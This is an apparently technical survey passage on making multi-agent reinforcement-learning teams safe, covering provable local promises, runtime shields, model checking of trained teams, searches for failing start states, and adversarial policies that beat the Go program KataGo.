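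Local promises provably guarantee the team's safety under two conditions. Together, the promises must imply the team's requirement, and the agents must be able to keep all of them from the start of the run. To test the second condition, a program lists every combination of an environment state and the current status of the promises, then deletes those in which an agent has already broken a promise. For each remaining combination, it looks for a set of permitted actions for each agent such that every joint choice from these sets leads to a combination still on the list. It deletes the combinations for which no such sets exist and repeats this step until nothing changes. If the starting combination remains, the agents can keep all their promises while choosing freely among their permitted actions. Because the program tests all the promises at once, two agents may rely on each other's promises.

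Adalat and colleagues use the permitted actions to build shields. A developer with a finished team could instead check that each network always stays within its permitted actions. For example, robot A might be permitted to enter the doorway only on even-numbered steps and robot B only on odd-numbered ones, and each only if the doorway is empty. A recurrent network can count steps, so each robot can follow its rule without seeing the other. The developer can then check the two networks separately, and if both pass, the robots can't enter together.

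These checks have to cover every feasible memory, so an estimated violation rate of 1.7% isn't enough for a strict guarantee. If the developer knew each agent's probability of breaking its promise at some point in a run, adding these probabilities would give an upper limit on the probability of an accident, but RNN-ProVe doesn't provide them.

Klukas and Neary (2026), in *Assume/Guarantee Contracts for the Compositional Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning of Heterogeneous Teams*, include probabilities in the promises. They divide a task into events, and each responsible agent must complete its event within a time limit and with a minimum probability, from any state in which the event could begin. In their example, three chess pieces move through a maze and open gates for one another by standing on pressure plates. The final plan has six events with estimated success rates between 0.98 and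 1. The product of these rates is about 0.96, which would be a lower bound on the team's probability of success if each rate were a true minimum. Klukas and Neary point out that the rates are averages over test runs, so success from the worst starting state could be less likely.

The guarantee also requires the team to carry out one event at a time and idle agents to stay out of the way. At the doorway, B has to stand aside while A crosses, which removes the problem but takes longer. The big box couldn't be moved this way, because both robots have to push it in the same step. The theory allows a pair to be responsible for a single event, but the developer would then have to check the pair together.

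Promises offer one answer to the survey's open question of when separate checks are enough. Marzari and colleagues also ask how verification should handle coordination that exists only in the agents' hidden states, which is harder to express as promises. For example, two robots might learn to take turns by counting steps, a rule nobody designed. They would never collide, but a developer who didn't know the rule couldn't express it as a pair of promises. A joint check of both memories would include the rule automatically, but it would require the kind of heavy computation that limited Hosseini and colleagues to nine steps.

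## Filtering actions while the team runs: shields

A developer who can't prove that a team's networks behave safely can instead restrict the networks' actions. A shield checks each action against a precomputed list and allows only those after which the team can still stay safe. Koenighofer, Bloem and colleagues review the method as a form of runtime enforcement in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*. The safety proof concerns the shield and a model of the environment, so the networks can be any size and can have memory.

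### Working backwards from a collision

Suppose the two robots at the doorway can't stop once they start. Each robot is parked on its own side, rolling towards the door, in the doorway, or through it. A parked robot can wait or start. If it starts, it is rolling after one step, in the doorway after two, and through after three. The robots collide if one enters the doorway while the other is in it or entering it.

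To compute a shield, a program works backwards through this model:

1. Mark every collision as lost.
2. Mark every state in which each joint action could lead to something already marked.
3. Repeat step 2 until no new states appear.

If both robots are rolling, or one is rolling while the other is in the doorway, they collide at the next step, so the program marks these states. It finds no others, because a parked robot can always wait. The unmarked states are the winning states, $W$. In state $s$, the shield allows the joint actions

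$$\{\vec a : \mathrm{Post}(s, \vec a) \subseteq W\},$$

where $\mathrm{Post}(s, \vec a)$ is the set of all states that could come next.

| Robot A | Robot B | What the shield allows |
|---|---|---|
| parked | parked | anything except both starting |
| rolling | parked | B waits |
| in the doorway | parked | B waits or starts |
| through | parked | B waits or starts |

A filter that looked only one step ahead would let both parked robots start because they wouldn't collide in that step, even though by the next step no action could prevent the crash.

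*Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling, 2024) calls the result the most permissive shield. It allows every action that any valid shield would allow, so it interferes as little as possible.

*Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (ElSayed-Aly, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2021) describes the calculation as a two-player game. The environment picks what the agents observe, the agents respond with a joint action, and the agents win if they never reach an unsafe state. The calculation doesn't use probabilities, so it treats a one-in-a-million outcome the same as a certain one.

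The model can leave out rewards and targets, and it can be coarse. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues suggest that a search-and-rescue team could base its model on low-resolution satellite images. Melcer, Amato and Tripakis, in *Shield Decentralization for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, could use one shield on four grid maps because their model tracks only the relative positions of two agents. But the model must include everything that can happen, because a shield computed from a faulty model can allow a collision. Melcer and colleagues report that several versions of their models had subtle but serious bugs, and they warn against relying too much on a model that may be inaccurate.

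### Blocking an action or replacing it

A shield can act before or after the network chooses. A pre-shield removes unsafe actions from the list of options, so the learning algorithm must be able to work with a changing list. A post-shield replaces the network's choice if it is unsafe. Pranger and Könighofer (2026) point out in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* that a post-shield works with any algorithm but can bias what the network learns. For example, if a robot proposes "start" and the shield makes it wait, the robot may credit "start" with the safe result.

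Many post-shields therefore add a penalty. The central shield of ElSayed-Aly and colleagues changes the actions of as few agents as possible and penalises only those agents. In their example of a narrow corridor, when one robot tries to step into the other's cell, the shield makes it stay where it is and deducts 1 from its reward. When a shield replaces an action, Melcer and colleagues train the network on two records of the step, one with the replacement action and its true reward and one with the proposed action and a penalty of 10.

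The difference matters if the developer wants to switch the shield off later, as in the flag-collection study. A network trained behind a pre-shield never tries a blocked action, so it cannot learn that the action is dangerous. A penalty trains the network to avoid the action but does not guarantee that it will.

ElSayed-Aly and colleagues gradually raised the collision penalty for agents that learned independently and without a shield. Collisions didn't reliably disappear, and on two of the four maps the agents stopped trying to reach their targets.

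### A small risk at every step

An absolute shield forbids any action that could end in a state from which safety is no longer certain. On a slippery floor, this can rule out every useful route. A probabilistic shield tolerates some risk. The tool TempestPy, which Pranger and Könighofer built on an extension of Storm, calculates

$$\mathrm{risk}(s,a) = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V(s'),$$

where $V(s')$ is the lowest probability of a later failure that any policy can achieve from $s'$. The shield allows an action if its risk is at most a threshold $\delta$. If no action qualifies, it allows the least risky ones.

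The threshold applies to each decision and doesn't limit the risk of a whole run. Suppose a robot crashes with probability 0.01 each time it crosses a doorway and could stay safely parked after any crossing. The risk of crossing is then always 0.01, so a shield with $\delta = 0.01$ allows it every time. Over 200 crossings, the probability of a crash is

$$1 - 0.99^{200} \approx 0.87.$$

Pranger and Könighofer write that the shield provably enforces the chosen threshold. This holds for a single action followed by the safest possible behaviour, but not for an agent that keeps taking permitted risks. A limit on the total risk, like the one Riley and colleagues set for their robots in the nuclear plant, avoids the problem. Setting $\delta = 0$ also avoids it, provided that the agent starts in a state from which safety is certain.

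The 2026 version of the tool can also compute shields for games with several players, protecting one group against the worst that the others could do. In the demonstration, an agent has to reach a goal without being caught by a patrolling opponent. The opponent follows a fixed route, but the shield guards against any behaviour. The shielded agent soon learned to reach the goal and kept avoiding the opponent, while the unshielded agent went on getting caught.

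The protected group could be a team of learners, but Pranger and Könighofer demonstrate the tool only with a single learner. The tool must list every state, so it works only for small models. They plan to add automatic model translation for PettingZoo, a common library of multi-agent environments.

### One shield for the team or one for each agent

A central shield monitors the actions that all the agents propose and corrects the joint action if necessary. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues tested one with two agents that had to reach targets on small grid maps. With a learning method designed for agents that interact only occasionally, the unshielded teams averaged between 0.2 and 0.9 collisions in the evaluation, depending on the map. The shielded teams had none, and earned higher rewards on three of the four maps. On one of these three, though, a simpler learning method without a shield also had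 no collisions and earned the highest reward.

Computing a central shield for more than two agents was infeasible on these maps, because the problem grows exponentially with the number of agents. The alternative is a factored shield, which divides the map into blocks of 3 by 3 cells and gives each block its own shield. An agent can cross a border between blocks only if the shields on both sides allow it. Otherwise, it stays where it is.

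One experiment tested factored shields with four agents in two layouts of a navigation task. During 20,000 training episodes, the unshielded agents had about 207 collisions in one layout and 14,419 in the other, while the shielded agents had none. But in the layout with more collisions, the unshielded agents earned higher rewards than the shielded ones.

Factored shields still need to know what nearby agents are about to do. Melcer and colleagues remove this requirement by giving each agent its own list of permitted actions, chosen so that every combination of actions from the lists is safe. Their algorithm starts from one safe joint action and tries to add further actions one at a time. For the two parked robots, it could run as follows:

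1. Start with both robots waiting.
2. Add "start" to A's list. A can now start while B waits, which is safe, so the action stays.
3. Try adding "start" to B's list. Both robots could then start together, so the algorithm rejects it.

A now has the right of way. If the algorithm had begun with B starting and A waiting, B would have it.

Each local shield must also track its own internal state without seeing what the other agents did, so the method requires all agents to observe the same safety-relevant information. *Shield Decomposition for Safe Reinforcement Learning in General Partially Observable Multi-Agent Environments* (Melcer, Amato and Tripakis, 2024) addresses teams whose members observe different things. *Learned Shields for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Melcer, Amato and Tripakis) describes how to learn a shield when the developer has neither a model nor a safety specification.

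Two agents with five actions each have 25 joint actions. On the grid maps, the central shield allowed an average of 23.30 of them and the decentralised shield 22.07. The difference is small, but it is averaged over all the shield's states, including many in which the agents are far apart. The lost actions are mostly in close encounters, where coordination matters most.

The teams had no violations in the tests with either type of shield. Without a shield, they had up to 12.3 violations per 100 test episodes on the grid maps, and up to 115.7 in a task where the agents had momentum but couldn't observe their speed. The shields calculated the speed from successive positions.

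Melcer and colleagues conclude that the shielded agents perform about as well as the others. But with random starting positions, the agents with decentralised shields scored 4 to 9 points less than the unshielded ones on three of the four maps. These losses are probably real, because each is more than twice its standard error, but they are modest compared with the best scores on these maps, which were between 78 and 89.

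This method still has to compute a central shield before dividing it up. Brorholt and colleagues avoid computing one. Their main example is a platoon of ten cars, nine of which they control. Each controlled car must keep the gap to the car in front above 0 and below 200 metres. A car in the middle can't guarantee this alone, because the car behind may hit it and leave it unable to move. Its shield therefore assumes that the car behind won't hit it, and the shield of the car behind guarantees this. The guarantees start with the last car, which has no car behind it.

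The agents must be ordered so that none relies on a guarantee from a later one, whereas in the method of Adalat and colleagues, the agents' promises can depend on each other. When such an order exists, computing separate shields is much faster than computing a central one. For three cars and a maximum gap of 50 metres, the central shield took 78 minutes to compute and the separate shields took 3 seconds. With the full 200 metres, the central computation was less than 3% complete after 12 hours.

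The gaps in the shielded platoon added up to 26,435 over 100 seconds, an average of about 29 metres. The best unshielded team averaged about 19 metres, but its cars drove so close together that they risked a crash. The shield may not account for the whole difference, because each shielded car learned to minimise only its own gap.

In a second task, ten units of a chemical plant had to buy and pass on material without overflowing or running dry. The shielded team's cost was 172, compared with 291 for the best unshielded team. These teams also used different learning methods, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the shield.

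| Type of shield | Largest team tested | Communication while running | Time to compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| central | 2 | all agents | under 2 minutes |
| factored | 4 | agents in the same area | under 2 minutes |
| decentralised | 2 | none | about 5 minutes |
| separate, with ordered guarantees | 10 | none | under 7 seconds |
| separate, with mutual promises | 3 | none | not reported |

The times are for different tasks, so they are only roughly comparable. All these teams are small, and the shields' models have a limited number of states. Marzari and colleagues note that most demonstrations of shielding have been in small, discrete environments.

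### Two robots that never enter

The doorway shield prevents every collision, but it always allows two parked robots to wait. If each network has learned to let the other robot go first, both robots wait forever, the shield never intervenes, and the probability that either robot gets through is 0.

A shield can cause deadlock. Suppose both robots' networks always propose "start" and the shield replaces both actions with "wait". The robots are then in the same situation at the next step, so the same thing happens again. Changing only one robot's action would solve this. With decentralised shields, the robot without the right of way can get stuck if the other robot has no reason to cross.

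A collision happens at a definite moment, so a shield can block the action that would make it unavoidable. The requirement that a robot "eventually gets through" has no definite moment of failure, because a robot that has waited for an hour could still go.

The two robots need five steps to get through one after the other. With a deadline of ten steps for both, the shield must prevent them from both waiting once only five steps remain. For this to work, the model needs a clock, and a robot that starts must be certain to arrive. If a motor might stall, however rarely, no absolute shield can guarantee the deadline.

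Yang and Yoshida (2026), in *Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, measured how much two equally safe shields can differ. The agents moved on a 4 by 4 grid where obstacles filled all but seven cells, and chose at random among the permitted actions. A cautious shield often kept them in place, while a permissive one allowed as many safe moves as the method could find. The table shows the share of runs with each result. "No safe action" means the shield couldn't find an action it could guarantee to be safe.

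| Agents | Range of view | Shield | Collision | No safe action | All reach targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | – | none | 72.7% | 0% | 27.3% |
| 2 | 2 cells | cautious | 0% | 0% | 5.1% |
| 2 | 2 cells | permissive | 0% | 0% | 92.9% |
| 2 | 0 cells | permissive | 0% | 32.5% | 29.5% |
| 3 | 1 cell | permissive | 0% | 41.4% | 25.6% |

With two agents that can see two cells, both shields prevent all collisions. The team with the permissive shield nearly always succeeds, but the team with the cautious shield nearly always fails and does worse than it did without a shield. When the agents' sight is limited, as in the last two rows, the permissive shield often runs out of safe actions, so a real robot would need a backup plan.

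In one task that Adalat and colleagues tested, a team with ordinary separate shields can't succeed. Two agents hold doors open by standing on pressure plates while a third, the runner, crosses to a goal. Until the runner reaches the goal, it must always have a way back. Without any guarantee about the holders' behavior, the runner's shield has to allow for them walking off at any time, so it stops the runner from going through the doors. If the holders are guaranteed not to abandon their plates, the shield can let the runner through and the team stays safe.

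Such promises make cooperation possible but don't ensure it. The logic they are written in has no "eventually" operator, so a promise can forbid a holder to leave its plate but can't require it to eventually reach the plate. The agents still have to learn to do that from the reward. Adalat and colleagues help them by trying several sets of promises during training, all of which provably keep the team safe, and favouring those that lead to higher rewards.

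### Shields and post-hoc checks compared

| | Shield | Post-hoc check |
|---|---|---|
| Result | the team stays safe, or each action stays within a risk limit | probabilities of accidents, success and teamwork |
| Policies covered | any policy that acts through the shield | the trained team, or a simplified copy of it |
| Model | every possible outcome that matters for safety | also the policies, the probabilities and the task |
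| Cost while running | a check at every step | none |
| Communication | none, local or central | none beyond what the team already uses |
| After retraining | the safety guarantee still holds | the developer has to repeat the check |

A shield's main advantage is that it can work with a policy that is unknown or still changing. During training, the networks change with every update, so there is no finished policy to check, but a shield can prevent accidents from the first random action onwards. A post-hoc check can't prevent these accidents, but it doesn't change the team's behaviour and can measure whether the robots get through the door or share the work evenly.

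A shield can add little running time, because the program does the difficult calculation in advance. In the six tasks of Adalat and colleagues, training with one standard method took at most 10% longer with their shields than without. This doesn't include the time spent searching for the promises, which went through up to 12,001 candidate sets in one task. With a central shield, real robots also have to send it their proposed actions and wait for an answer before every move, and training times in a simulator don't include that delay.

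Retraining doesn't affect an absolute shield's guarantee, but it can change how often the team succeeds. A new version of robot A might yield so often that no robot gets through the door. If the environment changes, for example if the floor becomes slippery, neither the shield nor the earlier check can be trusted until the developer updates the model.

A developer can combine the two methods by checking the team together with its shield. Yang and Yoshida do this in PRISM without fixing the policies, and compute the lowest and highest probabilities of a collision under any policy. If the highest is 0, the team is safe whatever its networks do. This approach is much less informative about goals, since at the doorway the probability of getting through could be anything from 0 to 1, depending on the networks.

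To check goals, the developer has to hold the networks fixed and build the induced Markov chain. COOL-MC's construction would need one more step to pass the network's action through the shield before looking up the outcomes. If the shield has an internal state, the model has to include it. The chain can also record when the shield intervenes.

Suppose that, while both robots are parked, each network proposes "start" with probability 0.5, and that it waits its turn once the other robot has moved. If both propose "start", the shield lets only A go. At each step, the shield intervenes with probability 0.25, both robots wait with probability 0.25, and exactly one starts with probability 0.5. The probability $x$ that the shield has to intervene during a crossing satisfies

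$$x = 0.25 + 0.25x,$$

so $x = 1/3$. With the shield, the robots never collide and always get through. Without it, they would collide in a third of crossings. A developer who looked only at the shielded team's success rate wouldn't see how much it depends on the shield.

A check can also show where a team needs a shield. Pranger and Könighofer mention a 2024 method by Corsi and colleagues that first verifies the network, then activates the shield only in the regions found to be unsafe. Leaving the shield off elsewhere saves running time and avoids unnecessary corrections.

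A team may not need to train with the shield from the start. Yang and Yoshida added the permissive shield to a finished policy for two agents on a 3 by 3 grid. The team reached its targets about as often as one that had trained with the shield, and neither had any collisions. On such a small grid, the agents had probably encountered every situation during training. In a larger environment, the shield's replacement action could take them somewhere they had never been in training, and the earlier check of the unshielded team would not show how well they cope there.

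## Failures that a passed check can leave in place

A pass from a model checker is a statement about a model. It carries over to a team in use only under four conditions. In the doorway example, where the robots collide in about 2.2% of crossings and the limit is 3%, any one of them can fail:

- The environment model is right. If a wet floor raises the probability that a meeting ends in a collision from 0.2 to 0.3, the figure for a whole crossing rises to 3.2%.
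- The property captures what is wanted. A limit on collisions between the robots doesn't cover a robot that hits a person.
- The starting states match those in use. If one crossing in ten begins with both robots already at the door, the average rises to 4.1%.
- The other agents behave as modelled. If someone replaces robot B with a robot that expects A to give way, the old figure no longer applies.

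### Searching for bad starting states

In their study of coordination failures, Gross and colleagues search for starting states from which a finished cooperative team does badly. Their agents use deep Q-learning, so each network estimates the total future reward for every action. Agents with a shared reward should expect roughly the same total. The method, called DisQ for "disagreeing Q-values", measures how far their expectations differ in a starting state $s$:

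$$D(s) = \sum_{i<j} \left| \max_a Q_i(o_i, a) - \max_a Q_j(o_j, a) \right|.$$

Here $o_i$ is what agent $i$ observes and $Q_i$ is its estimate. If one agent estimates a total of 100 and its only teammate estimates 20, $D(s)$ is 80. DisQ simulates the team from $s$ only if $D(s)$ exceeds a threshold, chosen so that about one random start in ten qualifies.

DisQ only filters starting states, so another method has to supply them. Gross and colleagues used random sampling and a genetic algorithm, which recombines and slightly alters the starts that led to the lowest rewards. As baselines, they used the same two methods without the filter. Each method was limited to 1,000 starts, and every experiment was repeated 25 times. They tested 16 teams of two to six agents in four simulated games. The agents shared one network in half of the teams and had separate networks in the rest.

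A run counts as a failure if its reward is among the lowest 5% of its team's randomly started runs. Random testing therefore has a failure rate of about 5%, however good the team is. The table shows some teams' failure rates over executed runs. In *Speaker Listener*, one agent, the speaker, can only send messages, and the other has to move to the speaker's target landmark. In *Knight Wizard Zombies*, two agents fight off zombies.

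| Game and team size | Networks | Random | Random, DisQ | Genetic | Genetic, DisQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Speaker Listener*, 2 | separate | 5.0% | 11.4% | 10.8% | 22.7% |
| *Simple Spread*, 3 | shared | 5.0% | 3.4% | 20.7% | 5.9% |
| *Simple Spread*, 4 | shared | 5.0% | 7.0% | 27.2% | 26.4% |
| *Knight Wizard Zombies*, 2 | shared | 5.2% | 4.6% | 5.7% | 5.2% |

DisQ worked best in *Speaker Listener*, where the filtered genetic search found 1,008 failures in 4,444 runs. The unfiltered search found 2,691 failures in 25,000 runs. But in the three-agent *Simple Spread* team, the filter removed most of the genetic algorithm's advantage.

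With four agents, the choice of starting states can determine whether the team passes a check. If a requirement allows such low rewards in at most 10% of runs, the team meets it from random starts, where the rate is 5%, but fails it from the starts the genetic algorithm selects, where the rate is 27.2%. Both figures are correct, so a developer has to know which starts resemble those in use. In *Knight Wizard Zombies*, the search made almost no difference because the agents' initial positions account for only 0.4% of the variation in reward.

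*Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, another tool that searches for settings in which trained agents fail. It does this without having to train an opponent for each search.

### Low rewards and broken requirements

A low reward is not the same thing as a broken requirement. In the landmark-covering task *Simple Spread*, Gross and colleagues also recorded collisions:

| Networks | Failures with a collision | Other runs with a collision |
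|---|---|---|
| shared | 22.1% | 15.9% |
| separate | 47.6% | 21.7% |

Most of the failures in the shared-network team, and about half of those in the separate-network team, would therefore not have violated a property that bans collisions. Detecting them would have required a different property, such as one about covering the landmarks.

The reverse problem is larger, since at least 89% of the runs with a collision had too high a reward to count as failures. Because failures make up 5% of runs, the two teams collided in about 16% and 23% of all runs. Both rates would be far over a 1% limit, and a few dozen random runs would be enough to show this.

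According to the paper, the reward functions penalise collisions, but the average rewards in the main experiment (−56.6 and −34.5 for the two-agent teams) match those in a separate test where the collision penalty had a weight of zero. Collisions therefore probably didn't affect the reward in the main experiment, which would explain why low rewards are such a poor guide to collisions.

In *Speaker Listener*, the listener ended up nearest to a wrong landmark in about 99% of failures, but also in about 64% of the other runs, or 66% overall. The standard version of the game has three landmarks, so a listener that ignored every message would also be wrong about two-thirds of the time. These teams may never have learned to communicate. Requiring the listener to reach the right landmark in 80% of runs would have exposed this. A test that looks for a team's worst 5% of runs compares them with the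 team's usual behaviour, so it can miss a team that usually fails.

Developers can write better properties by starting from measures of teamwork. *Coordination Matters* (2026) suggests measuring how often agents get in each other's way or choose the same task, whether joint actions succeed, how evenly the agents share the useful work, and how many actions they waste. A limit on any of these could be written as a PCTL property if the model records the relevant events.

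### A robot from another team

Replacing one agent's policy changes the induced Markov chain and can lead the team into states that the old chain doesn't contain.

Suppose a developer trains two pairs of robots for the doorway. In the first pair, A goes first and B waits until A is through. In the second, B goes first and A waits. Both pairs pass every check, with a collision probability of 0 and a success probability of 1. The table shows what happens if the developer exchanges one robot.

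| | B from pair 1 (waits) | B from pair 2 (goes first) |
|---|---|---|
| A from pair 1 (goes first) | both get through | collision |
| A from pair 2 (waits) | neither moves | both get through |

Trained agents can do well with their training partners but fail with partners from separate training runs. *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues, 2026) reports this in *Overcooked V2*, a newer version of the cooking game. In one layout, ordinary agents averaged 172 points with their training partners and 36 with the others. In another, the average fell from 194 to −30. The agents had learned arbitrary habits that only their training partners shared.

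Chirra and colleagues largely closed this gap by having language models write the policies as computer programs. The models were told to make each program work with unknown partners, but they could test it only by letting it play with itself. Programs by Claude Fable 5.1 scored 200 with their own partners and 196 with independently written ones in the first layout, and 231 and 218 in the second. Programs by Claude Opus 5 still fell from 209 to 120 in the second layout. The same model wrote the independent partners from the same instructions, so a partner from another source might be harder to work with.

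A change of partner can also be harmless. In *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) trained agents for the cooperative card game *Yokai* with Other-Play, a method that discourages arbitrary habits. They varied technical details such as the type of network and the learning-rate schedule. Agents scored 4.89 on average with independently trained partners from the same implementation and 4.85 with partners from a different one. However, they kept only the 11 of 22 implementations whose agents played well with their own partners, so the result is only weak evidence about incompetent partners or partners trained by another method.

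A developer who doesn't know agent A's future partner can keep A's network fixed, let the partner take any action the model allows, and compute the highest collision probability that any partner could cause. A pass then covers every partner that obeys the model's rules, but few useful policies would pass, as with the strict separate checks of the doorway robots. *On Assessing The Safety of Reinforcement Learning algorithms Using Formal Methods* (2021) instead models one adversary that learns to cause collisions, and verifies a grid-world agent with and without defences against it. This check is less pessimistic, but its result applies only to that adversary.

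### Opponents that learned to beat a Go program

The best-known failures against unfamiliar opponents come from the board game Go. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, which had learned by playing against itself and was far better than any human. They kept its network fixed and trained an opponent, called an adversarial policy, solely to beat it. They could query the network but couldn't read its weights.

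An adversary trained to beat KataGo, a Go program, won more than 97% of games against it at superhuman strength, using less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. Even amateurs could beat the adversary. It won by luring KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then capturing the ring. KataGo still lost 72% of games when it searched ten million positions per move. KataGo's policy hadn't changed, so its excellent results against other opponents were still correct, but they didn't apply to this one.

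An earlier adversary in the same study depended on how the game was scored. It left a few weak stones inside KataGo's territory, and when KataGo passed, the adversary ended the game by passing too. Human players would normally agree that such stones are dead and remove them before scoring. Under the computer rules used for the match, the stones remain and the territory around them doesn't count. This adversary won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. A tester who scored the same final positions by the human convention would probably have recorded many wins for KataGo, so a small error in the environment model's scoring rule could have hidden the failure.

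Wang and colleagues then blocked the trick by stopping KataGo from passing too early, but a newly trained adversary found the attack on rings. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three broader defences. The first came from KataGo's developers, who had added positions from known attacks to its training. For the second, Tseng and colleagues trained an adversary and a defender against each other for nine rounds. For the third, they built a new Go program with a different type of network, a vision transformer. They trained new adversaries against all three.

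| Defended program | Attack | Positions searched per move | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | "gift" of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds | new ring attack | 512 | 81% |
| After nine rounds | new ring attack | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences made attacks harder, but none of them stopped every attack. After nine rounds of training, more search almost stopped the new adversary, but the last adversary from those rounds still won 42% of games with a search of 65,536 positions per move.

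KataGo has had stronger networks since then, the latest in April 2026, but nobody seems to have published an attempt to attack any network newer than May 2024. The networks' ratings come from games against other KataGo networks, so a higher rating isn't evidence that the weakness is gone.

*Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks in Legends of Code and Magic* (2026) found that card-playing agents that were nearly equal in games against each other were 28 points apart against an opponent trained to exploit them, though each agent had only one training run. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that the PATROL defence works with one attacker and one defender if the defender knows the attacker beforehand, but fails when the number of attackers changes and they retrain.

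All of these opponents work against the other player, whereas a teammate normally doesn't. The Go results therefore suggest how badly a fixed policy can do, but they don't indicate how often it will fail with an ordinary partner. The *Overcooked V2* scores are better evidence about ordinary partners.

### What one failed run can prove

A single collision shows that a team fails the requirement never to collide, as long as the simulator is right. The developer should save the complete starting state and the random numbers so that anyone can replay the run. The genetic algorithm of Gross and colleagues fixes only the agents' initial positions and redraws the rest of the starting state each time, so the same test case can fail once and pass the next time.

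A single collision doesn't show that a team exceeds a 1% collision limit, because the limit allows some collisions. A search's failure rate doesn't show this either, because the search deliberately favours bad starts. The 27.2% failure rate found by search in *Simple Spread* is therefore not an estimate of how often the team would fail in use.

If the 1% limit has to hold from every starting state, the developer can rerun the team from the worst start found in the search. Ten collisions in 300 new runs would be strong evidence of a violation, since a team with a true collision rate of 1% would have that many in only about one in a thousand such tests. The runs have to be new because the start may have looked worst in the search only by chance.

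A search that finds no failure is only weak evidence that a policy is safe. The defended Go program usually beat the adversaries it had trained against, so a test with those adversaries would have suggested that it was safe, but a new adversary beat it in 81% of games. DisQ's filter can also hide failures. In the two-agent *Simple Spread* team with a shared network, 74% of failures had no large disagreement at any step, and in *Knight Wizard Zombies* the share was 63% or 85%, depending on the type of training. The rule that 300 runs without a failure exclude a failure rate above 1% doesn't apply here, because it requires independent runs from the starting states that occur in use.

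Tests on the real robots can reveal wrong assumptions in the model. A developer can run the robots on a wet floor, with new partners or from unusual positions, and compare the results with the model checker's prediction. If the predicted collision rate is 2.2% and 1,000 real crossings produce 45 collisions, at least one of the model's assumptions is almost certainly wrong. Repeating the test with only the floor or only the partner changed can show which.
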